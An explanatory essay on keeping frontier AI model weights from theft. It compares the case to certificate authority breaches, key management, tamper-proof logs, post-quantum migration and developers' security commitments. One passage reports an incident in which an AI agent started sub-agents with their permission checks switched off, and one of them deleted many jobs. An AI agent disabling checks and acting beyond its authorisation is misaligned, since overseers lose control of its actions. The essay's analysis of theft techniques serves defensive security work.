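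Browsers also withdraw trust from certificate authorities when nothing has been stolen. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Chrome continued to accept existing certificates until they expired, which gave websites time to switch to another authority.

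Google could judge Entrust on its record because certificate authorities must report their failures publicly, including small ones. For example, PKIoverheid's *TSP KPN Findings in 2025 ETSI Audit*, posted on Mozilla's public tracker, describes an auditor's finding about anti-malware software at the telecoms company KPN. The authorities concerned had issued no certificates of the relevant kind for almost two years.

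### Microsoft's forgotten key

Microsoft's stolen key signed login tokens, short messages that confirm someone has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge tokens for other people's accounts. In May and June 2023 the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used it to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

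The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concludes in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "should never have occurred". The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft's system for business accounts replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand. After that manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

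The 2016 key should have worked only for consumer accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, but it had not properly updated the software that checked which kind of key had signed a token. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. The two mistakes together gave the hackers access to essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's online email service.

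The State Department noticed first, on June 15. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and its staff had written an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" to flag unusual entries. The alert had given false alarms before, but they investigated anyway. The Commerce Department had a cheaper licence, so Microsoft had not collected that log for it and could not supply it afterwards.

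Microsoft investigated 46 theories of the theft, including that an insider took the key when it was created and that the attacker had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key, and lacked the logs to find out.

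### What a custodian of weights can copy

The payment authority's smartcard is the best evidence from either case for keeping a secret inactive when it isn't needed. DigiNotar needed its other keys only briefly, each time it signed a list, and could have activated them just then. A developer can do the same with the keys to backups and old checkpoints, but not with a serving copy, which has to stay readable all day. An intrusion there would also do more damage. DigiNotar's intruder could sign only while connected to the HSM, whereas someone with the same control over an ordinary server full of accelerators could copy the weights and no longer need access.

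DigiNotar had also passed audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that its management system for issuing certificates met European standards, and a separate security firm regularly tested its defences. Yet Prins found outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on any server he investigated. An auditor can correctly report that a company has good procedures and still miss a weak password. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) had warned in an audit report that errors or fraud might go undetected and that its conclusions might not hold later. After the breach, Schultze questioned in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (2011) whether the audit for DigiNotar's strictest type of website certificate was up to date.

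An AI developer's certificate deserves the same caution. Auditors of certificate authorities have settled standards to check against, while the SL5 requirements for weights are still a draft. A better test than certification would be to hire people to try to extract a harmless file, the same size as the model, from the enclave.

The Microsoft case suggests looking for neglected copies. A developer may have checkpoints from an abandoned experiment, or a model it lent to a partner two years ago. Software could record the age and owner of every copy and raise an alarm when nobody has reconfirmed the reason for keeping it. The board also recommends replacing keys automatically. On a monthly schedule, for instance, the 2016 key and its successors would have been replaced about 80 times by 2023. A developer can replace the keys that encrypt its weights, but it can't routinely replace the weights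 themselves with different numbers that do the same job.

The board also recommended separate keys for separate customers, which limits the damage from a stolen key because each key opens only part of the system. This works poorly for model weights, because a thief who decrypts any one copy gets the whole model, even if the developer encrypts each copy under its own data key.

### Logs that an intruder cannot edit

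DigiNotar's certificate servers stored their logs on their own disks, where the intruder had full control. The log on the server for government certificates had a gap of about eight hours. The HSM kept its own log but deleted it when switched off, and it had been switched off before Fox-IT arrived. Investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could treat a suspicious log entry as a clue, but they could not take the absence of such entries as proof that nothing had happened. With one exception, certificates from every authority on those servers could no longer be trusted, including the many that were probably genuine.

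DigiNotar's customers could replace all their certificates without knowing which were fraudulent. A developer that can't tell from its logs whether its weights were stolen would have no equivalent precaution, because it can't make any copy that was taken useless.

Good evidence is easier to collect for weights, though, because they are so large that a theft over the network would show up in a simple count of outgoing data. Equipment at the network boundary could record how many bytes went out each minute and send the count to a separate team. At eight bytes per count, a year's record for one connection takes about 4 megabytes, so keeping it for decades would cost almost nothing. Even if an intruder erased every log on the servers, this record could rule out many thefts, although it would not show what the bytes contained.

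Microsoft's experience is a reason to keep such records for a long time. The board wants cloud companies to keep logs of access to a key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and to keep some kinds of log for ten years or more. Weights have no expiry date, so a developer might keep its records for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### Who would notice stolen weights?

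In both cases, outsiders discovered the misuse because the forgeries had to pass through systems that other people could see. The false Google certificate had to be sent to strangers' browsers to be useful, and the forged tokens left entries in a log that the State Department could read. But someone who steals model weights can run them on private machines with no internet connection. Outsiders might notice if the thief sold access and the answers resembled a known model's, but they would see little evidence if a state used the model for its own research.

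So a developer has to rely more on its own checks. DigiNotar's comparison of certificates with office records is a good one to copy. Software could search every storage system for weight files and compare them with the list of approved copies. The software should also raise an alarm if the search stops running, since DigiNotar's check wasn't working when the intruder began signing.

Outsiders can still help detect theft when weights are on rented machines. The board recommends that cloud companies give customers a log of all access to their business data, including the cloud company's own access, for at least six months and at no extra charge. An AI developer could then write its own alert for suspicious access, like Big Yellow Taxi. A cloud company that stole the weights could leave entries out of the log, but its technicians and intruders would find that harder if they didn't control the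 log.

### How Certificate Transparency works

DigiNotar helped to persuade engineers at Google to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes false certificates hard to hide. It works like this:

1. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which promises to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically a day.
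3. The website presents the receipts with its certificate, and the major browsers reject a certificate without enough of them.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates they did not order.

The logs are designed so that nobody can remove an entry undetected. Suppose a log holds certificates A, B, C and D. The log's software computes a hash of each one, then a hash of the A and B hashes together and another of the C and D hashes. It then hashes those two together to produce a single top hash, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing any certificate would change the top hash.

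To prove that certificate C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can then recompute the top hash and compare it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers have to compare the top hashes they receive.

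If this system had been in place in 2011 and DigiNotar's intruder had logged the certificate for google.com, Google could have seen it by about July 11, more than three weeks before the mass attack. Browsers would have rejected the certificate if it had not been logged.

### A log of copies

A developer could keep a similar log for its weights. Before releasing any data key, the key service would send an entry to an outside log and wait for a receipt. An intruder who used the service to decrypt a backup would then leave a record that the developer's own administrators could not delete.

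| Event | What the log could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A machine receives a data key | Which machine, when, and who approved it | Anything the machine does with the readable weights |
| Couriers move an encrypted drive | The seal number and a signature at each end | A duplicate that someone made before sealing |
| Staff delete a copy | The date, the drive and the witnesses | Copies that nobody ever logged |

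A fully public log would show attackers where the copies are. The developer could instead publish only a hash of each entry combined with a long random number, and give the entries and random numbers to an auditor, who could check them against the published hashes. Without the random numbers, an outsider could guess likely entries, hash them and look for a match. The public would learn only how many events there had been and roughly when they happened.

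Such a log would be most useful for settling disputes about past events. If a regulator ordered a developer to destroy a model, the developer could not then shorten its list of copies. The log could also expose careless practice, such as a hundred releases in a month when the developer had reported ten.

The log would be much weaker than Certificate Transparency at exposing theft. Browsers won't accept a false certificate without a receipt from a log, but a thief can run stolen weights on their own computer without one. Like the record of a key ceremony, the log also can't prove that no other copy exists.

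### Could anyone withdraw trust from an AI developer?

Browser makers have power over certificate authorities because nearly every visitor to a website uses one of a few browsers, and a website can easily buy a certificate from another authority. Browser makers also publish their rules in advance. No one has quite this combination of powers over an AI developer.

Among private firms, cloud companies come closest to having the power that browser makers have over certificate authorities, since they could refuse to host a model whose owner guards it badly. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they would lose money by refusing. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, and a developer could reasonably suspect them of using security as an excuse to remove a competitor. Customers who had built products around one developer's model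 would find it harder to replace than a certificate. The Dutch government's request for an exemption suggests that important customers might ask for one too.

Governments have more power, as the US order of June 2026 showed when it took two of Anthropic's models out of service, though that order did not concern the custody of weights. The government also did not explain the order in detail, whereas browser makers discuss most of their cases in public. A government that wanted similar authority over custody would need to publish its requirements and let developers contest its decisions.

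When browsers rejected DigiNotar, its false certificates stopped working for everyone who installed the update. But shutting down an AI developer's service would not stop a stolen copy of its model from running. Regulators would therefore have to act before a theft, as browsers did with Entrust, when they responded to years of reported failures without waiting for a break-in. That would work only if developers had to report their failures.

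## Can stolen weights be revoked, or weak encryption replaced?

The owner of a stolen key can rotate it or revoke it. Rotation means replacing the key with a new one, usually on a schedule, and revocation means telling everyone who relies on the key to stop accepting it. Rotation helps even if nobody notices the theft. If the owner replaces a key every 90 days and the old one then stops working, a thief who copies it on a random day can use it for 45 days on average.

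A signing key can be revoked or replaced because it is useful only while other people accept its signatures. Browser makers made DigiNotar's false certificates useless without finding the intruder, and they are now withdrawing trust from a whole type of key. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, reports that Chrome and Mozilla have both announced a move away from P-256, a common kind of elliptic-curve key. On December 4, Garrett estimated that Chrome's timetable gave certificate authorities about a week to move their root and intermediate keys to a stronger curve. Once Chrome stops trusting the old keys, a thief who still has a stolen P-256 intermediate key will no longer be able to use it to deceive Chrome users.

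Rotation helps less when the key encrypts files. The new key protects whatever the owner encrypts from then on, but a thief who took the old key and the old files can still read them, and the same applies to stolen weights.

### Nobody has to accept a copied model

Someone who runs stolen weights doesn't need anyone else to accept them, and can delete any code that tries to contact the developer. The developer can spend months training a replacement, but the stolen model will still work.

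Changing the weights doesn't revoke a stolen copy either. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Its owner could change the weights to 4 and 1.5 and get the same answers, but a stolen copy with the old weights would still work. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber et al., 2026) describes a version of this technique that reorders and rescales the units inside a network, perhaps every time a device starts, to confuse attackers who measure a chip's power use.

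Reshuffling might hinder a slow theft, since layers copied before and after a reshuffle would not work together. But an intruder could first save a complete snapshot inside the data centre, then send it out gradually.

### Waiting for the model to age

A stolen model loses value over time. If a free open-weight model catches up with it after nine months, a criminal has at most nine months to sell access. An egress limit that makes the theft take 58 days uses up about a fifth of that time.

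A model's capacity for harm declines much less with age. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it can probably still do so in ten years. The danger from hacking should fall faster, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws an old one would exploit. Many machines never receive those fixes, though, and a thief can fine-tune an old model or give it better tools. A competitor that steals a model to help train its own may get most of the benefit within weeks.

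### Marks that trace a leak

A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, or train the model to give a distinctive reply to secret prompts. The second method is more convenient because the developer can test a suspicious public service by sending it the prompts.

As Oesch and colleagues point out, a mark shared by every copy shows only who made the model. To find out which copy leaked, the developer needs a different mark in each one. But a thief with two copies can compare them and see which weights differ. The marks also have to survive fine-tuning and distillation, and the test for them must not implicate an innocent party. If the test has a 1% chance of wrongly matching each of 200 marked copies, it will produce about two false matches on average.

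Marked copies also complicate custody because each has its own hash, so the developer has to sign and record each one separately. A mark could still help in court or in a diplomatic dispute if someone outside the thief's organisation can query or examine the stolen model, but it doesn't stop the thief from using the model privately.

### Weights that need a secret to work

Some researchers try to make a stolen file useless on its own. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaLoc, which picks out a small set of weights that matter most to the model's performance, stores them separately, and sets them to zero in the main file. An authorised user puts them back to unlock the model.

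Earlier locks tended to fail when the owner later fine-tuned the model, because the training overwrote the lock. AdaLoc avoids this by changing only the secret weights, which are stored separately, during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification test with 100 categories, a fine-tuned AdaLoc model without its secret weights was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as guessing. Models with the earlier locks still scored 76 to 93% without authorisation in the same setup.

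These results come from image classifiers and older language models such as BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters at most. Wang and colleagues also assume that the thief has limited suitable training data. A state that had stolen nearly all of a frontier model might have plenty, and could try to retrain the missing part.

Researchers have already defeated a related lock called HPNN, which lets a model work properly only with a secret key held in the device. According to Oesch and colleagues, the researchers recovered information about the key from the locked weights and the model's output scores, without reading the key itself.

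Even an unbroken lock wouldn't make a stolen model revocable. Once a thief has the missing weights, the developer can't take them back, and any copy that is serving requests must contain them. For a file on the developer's own disks, ordinary encryption is better because it hides every weight. Locks make more sense as an extra layer for models that customers run on their own equipment.

### A stolen encrypted copy can wait

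A thief who gets only an encrypted copy of the weights can keep it on a cheap disk for years and read it if they ever obtain the old data key or if someone finds a way to break the encryption.

Re-encrypting the original weights doesn't change the thief's copy. Replacing the key-encryption key doesn't help either, because the thief has probably also taken the data key encrypted under the old key-encryption key, and can still attack that encryption.

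If a developer wants its encrypted weights to stay secret for five years and needs two years to replace an algorithm everywhere, the old algorithm has to stay secure for seven years from the start of the replacement, because someone could steal a file on the last day before the switch. Ageing reduces the value of an encrypted copy more than that of a readable one, because a thief who can't decrypt the file until 2036 gets a ten-year-old model.

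The developer's risk depends on which kind of encryption the thief has to break. Developers normally use symmetric encryption for the weights themselves. The best known general quantum attack would cut the search for a 256-bit key from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still far out of reach. Public-key algorithms are more exposed because they depend on particular mathematical problems staying hard, and a large enough quantum computer could solve the ones most systems use today. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on replacing the algorithms for digital signatures and key establishment.

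The custody of weights depends on public-key algorithms in at least four places:

| Use | What it does for weights | What someone who breaks it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Lets two machines agree on a temporary key before weights or data keys cross a network | Read the traffic, including old recordings |
| Key wrapping | Encrypts a data key so that only one recipient can open it | Recover the data key, including from old recordings |
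| Code signing | Shows that software for the enclave is approved | Get malicious software accepted |
| Attestation | Shows which device is running which software | Make an unapproved machine look approved |

The first two are more urgent because a later break exposes data that someone recorded earlier. A signature forged after a break doesn't change what a machine has already accepted.

An archive sealed by seven custodians would stay well protected even if public-key encryption were broken. It uses symmetric encryption for the weights, and Shamir's method protects the key without relying on the difficulty of any mathematical problem. The risk arises when the developer sends the archive to another site and transmits the data key encrypted under that site's public key. Someone who recorded the message and copied the drive could decrypt the weights if they ever broke the public-key algorithm.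 Couriers could carry the key separately instead, which is slower but leaves no network message to record.

### The warnings of December 2, 2026

Replacing weak encryption became an urgent problem on December 2, 2026. That day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography people now rely on. The agencies added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

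The same day, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The two main algorithms are ML-KEM, for establishing keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both standards from the US agency NIST. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

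In its technical guidance, the NSA asks operators to list the algorithms each system uses and look for unapproved ones. Where an upgrade isn't yet possible, the agency accepts larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys or the elliptic curve P-384, as a stopgap. It also accepts a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an older key exchange. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that this reverses the agency's earlier advice and takes it as a sign of haste.

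The deadlines come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June. According to Matishak and Martin, it gives agencies until 2035 to finish, but their most valuable and sensitive systems must switch key establishment by 2030 and signatures by 2031. The earlier date for key establishment makes sense because recorded traffic is already at risk. AI developers have no such deadline for their own systems, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four others backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

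Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the agencies were referring to the two companies' findings. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They now plan to move their critical systems first and the rest in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

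### What the companies and agencies have not said

Neither the companies nor the agencies have published the method, the algorithms it affects or the cost of an attack. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", because the NSA's guidance tells operators to look for them in particular while accepting P-384 and RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would expect this guidance to accept them with or without a new attack.

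Chrome's plans support Valsorda's reading. Garrett points out that Chrome will reject P-256 intermediate keys but keep accepting 2,048-bit RSA, even though NIST rates P-256 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. That would be odd if P-256 were as strong as everyone believed. On December 7, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarised a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the findings concern elliptic curves. So 256-bit curves are probably weaker than people thought, but nobody outside a small group knows by how much.

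Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that works now but that few organisations can afford. That cost would reassure most people, but not an AI developer whose most serious attackers, on RAND's scale, can spend up to $1 billion on one operation.

The discoveries also make the unreleased models' weights more valuable to steal. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the models to look for the same weaknesses, perhaps to open encrypted files stolen earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

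### The separate result about lattices

On November 30, two days before the warning, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the replacement algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Many people confused this result with the agencies' warning, which concerns algorithms already in wide use. Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings are unrelated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also said that the newer discovery concerned other algorithms, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

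The lattice attack needs a large quantum computer and far too much work to be practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Earlier attacks need much less work and are already impractical. The new attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice grows, but both standards keep that dimension fixed at 256 and add strength in another way.

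CIRG still expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support, and combining algorithms that depend on different mathematics. If the combination is well designed, an attacker has to break both algorithms to recover a data key in transit. CIRG also wants systems designed so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly, because the new algorithms may also need to be replaced.

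### Keys built into hardware

Replacing an algorithm can take one update in software, but it is much harder in a chip. Many computers keep their identity key in a small security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). Garrett says most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Their owners can switch from P-256 to RSA, but RSA signs much more slowly.

They could also store a strong new key in an ordinary file, but that might be worse. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in hardware is still safer than a strong one on disk. He can't tell whether it does, because the cost of breaking P-256 is secret.

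Accelerators and server processors pose the same problem for weights. They use built-in keys to sign attestation reports, and often to check their own firmware. If a chip can't use a post-quantum signature, the developer may have to wait for the next generation and replace the whole fleet. The NSA warned buyers of national security systems about "costly hardware replacement" for this reason. Meanwhile, the developer can release data keys only to processors on its own list, in buildings it knows, and require a person to approve anything unusual. But if the list identifies processors only by their signatures, someone who can forge signatures can impersonate a listed one.

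Valsorda also points out that adding a new signature algorithm doesn't make signatures secure while anything still trusts a vulnerable key. If a developer upgrades 9,990 of its 10,000 servers, an attacker who can forge the old signatures can still install malicious software on the other ten, each of which may hold a complete copy of the weights.

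## How close are AI developers to such custody today?

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. SL3 should keep out criminal gangs but not a foreign intelligence agency. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the story, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

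### A rating from outside

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, because many of the controls that separate one level from the next can't be seen from outside. An outsider might find an exposed server, but can't check whether an administrator really needs a colleague's approval to copy a file. A rating made this way could be too high or too low.

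Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has since studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier developers in general as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. These judgements may not be independent, since people who study the subject tend to rely on the same few sources.

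Anthropic's own statements fit the rating quite well. According to Faisal, in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current protections: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

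Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters more for the rating than its exclusion of states. SL3 isn't expected to stop a capable state, but RAND's third category of attacker includes an employee with real access. In the May 2025 policy, "sophisticated" insiders meant anyone with access to the systems that process the weights. If it still does, Anthropic isn't claiming to meet all of SL3, and "just below" is about right, even though the assessors assessed the company only from the outside.

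### Ten controls and one unmonitored agent

A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the ten controls that Anthropic says protect its weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and a list of permitted programs. Anthropic also restricts where in the cloud staff may store weights, makes privileged administrators log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive commands from unapproved networks. It redacted its caveats to six of the ten controls and did not identify the six. Readers therefore can't tell whether, for example, the limits on outgoing data cover every connection.

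An incident described in the same report is better evidence about custody than the list. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still did not cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

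Nothing in the blogger's account suggests that the agents accessed any weights. But a company that discovers an unauthorised action through the damage it causes would not discover the theft of weights that way, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, because it is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with weaker security than others, and it thinks attackers are improving faster than defences. As Anthropic and other developers make distillation and anonymous access more difficult, stealing the weights also becomes a more attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

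### What developers have promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third version of the policy, which replaced that one (Anthropic, 2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For the most capable models, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4.

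This comparison uses three older documents: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). All three companies have since released much stronger models and may have changed their rules.

| Developer | Security named | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for itself (2026) | At least its current "ASL-3" protections, aimed at non-state attackers | Models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons |
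| Anthropic, for itself (2026) | No level named, but research projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers | Models that could automate AI research |
| Anthropic, for the industry (2026) | Roughly SL4 | Models that could help create novel weapons or automate AI research |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 | Models that could seriously help with weapons, hacking or manipulation |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL3, then SL4 | Models that could speed up AI research, then automate it |
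| OpenAI (2025) | The company's own "High" standard, a list of controls | Models with "High" capability in a dangerous field |
| xAI (2025) | Enough to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state | Critical information about its models |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both consider SL4 right for a model that can do AI research on its own. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presented its levels as recommendations, so neither company had firmly promised to reach SL4 unilaterally.

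Anthropic recommends stricter controls on insiders than it plans to adopt itself. It says a developer of models that automate research should limit the ability of every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using them. That would cover an executive who orders employees who are custodians of an archive to cooperate. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The logs could expose a chief executive's misuse but would not prevent it.

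The main text of the policy sets no security standard for cloud providers, but it requires the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, to check that major contracts such as deployment partnerships are consistent with it. The November 2025 dispute over whether the staff of Amazon, Google and Microsoft count as attackers therefore remains largely unresolved.

### Who checks?

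Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. It must also get one, which may stay private, if asked by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that also approves the choice of reviewers. The reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, which suits most of the report but is a different skill from breaking into a data centre. Each year an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. It doesn't check whether the procedures worked, and DigiNotar had passed an audit of its own procedures before it was hacked.

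METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact their text. Anthropic did neither. It has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators. If that access extended to security, it would answer the company's objection to RAND's rating.

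OpenAI's 2025 framework called for regular security audits by outside firms. Readers would learn more from a published summary of one audit than from the anonymous sources, and the summary need not include anything useful to a thief. It could give the level tested, the number of attempts and whether anybody got the weights.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", so it must cover insiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could apparently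 comply by describing modest protections and keeping to them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign state that quietly copied a model to use in its own research would probably not trigger that duty. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. This would be a clear improvement, because the sooner other developers hear of a theft, the sooner they can look for the same intruder.

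Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An introductory passage in the Act mentions model theft and securing weights, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, each developer should name the attackers it intends to resist, including insiders and non-state external attackers.

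The law requires developers to protect their weights but lets them decide how well. Certificate authorities have much less freedom, because browser makers write detailed requirements and reject authorities that don't meet them.

### Can SL5 be ready by 2028 or 2029?

The SL5 Task Force doesn't expect any developer to operate at the highest security level soon. It wants a developer to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach that level within six months of deciding to. Some of the work takes longer than six months, so it has to start years earlier.

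Accelerators are probably the slowest part. If a new chip takes three years from first design to delivery, a developer that wants secure chips in 2029 has to agree the security features with the chipmaker in 2026. Buildings come next, because guarded entrances and isolated network sections are much cheaper to plan from the start than to add later. In October 2026, as construction of its own sites sped up, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. Vetting and training custodians takes months.

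The draft's open questions about accelerators, private vetting and training across isolated sites make this planning harder. The lack of a number for the limit on outgoing data does too, because an engineer can't choose the hardware for a connection without knowing how much data it may carry.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the timetable is ambitious but not absurd. In May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security rules to find out how much the rules would reduce productivity. It had not added comparably strict physical security, but it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon.

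Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at which point its own recommendation would call for roughly SL4. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but it has not said that those improvements would amount to SL4. If all these dates hold, the models will be worth a major state operation to steal for months or years before they are adequately protected.

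### Would it slow research too much?

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access. Mehta writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow model development. A researcher who waits a day for approval runs fewer experiments, and competitors without such rules pull ahead. In its policy, Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety measures generally, saying that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

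As a rough calculation, suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security slows its research by 10%, or about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than about 13 percentage points. However, a thief doesn't get the developer's chips or researchers, so a theft might erase only half the lead. The security would then have to cut the chance by about 27 points.

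These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's roadmap gives no figure for the loss of productivity that the company has been testing. The calculation also considers only the developer's lead in the race. A stolen model that helps someone build a weapon is a disaster even if the developer stays nine months ahead, and this is the better reason to accept slower research.

Security projects also compete with each other for staff. Anthropic moved the deadline for its isolated-network project from May to September 2026 because it wanted the same people to work on ordinary improvements first. That was probably the right order, since attackers will exploit ordinary weaknesses long before they attempt an attack that only an isolated network would stop.

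### Can anything stop a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Recent news gives this view some support. The same Reuters account describes a *New York Times* report that hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI-driven tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not confirm that report either. If it is true, agencies with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company also failed to keep them out.

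But SL4 security would be useful even though it is imperfect. A leading state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the weights, rather than one of the hundred or more routine operations it can run each year. However, a state might well give the weights of the world's best model that priority.

Another reply is that governments should help. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with developers. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, puts more of the responsibility on the companies, which she says could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". The two proposals complement each other, because companies can't be expected to know what a foreign intelligence service is planning, but they can log all their employees' AI agents without classified information.

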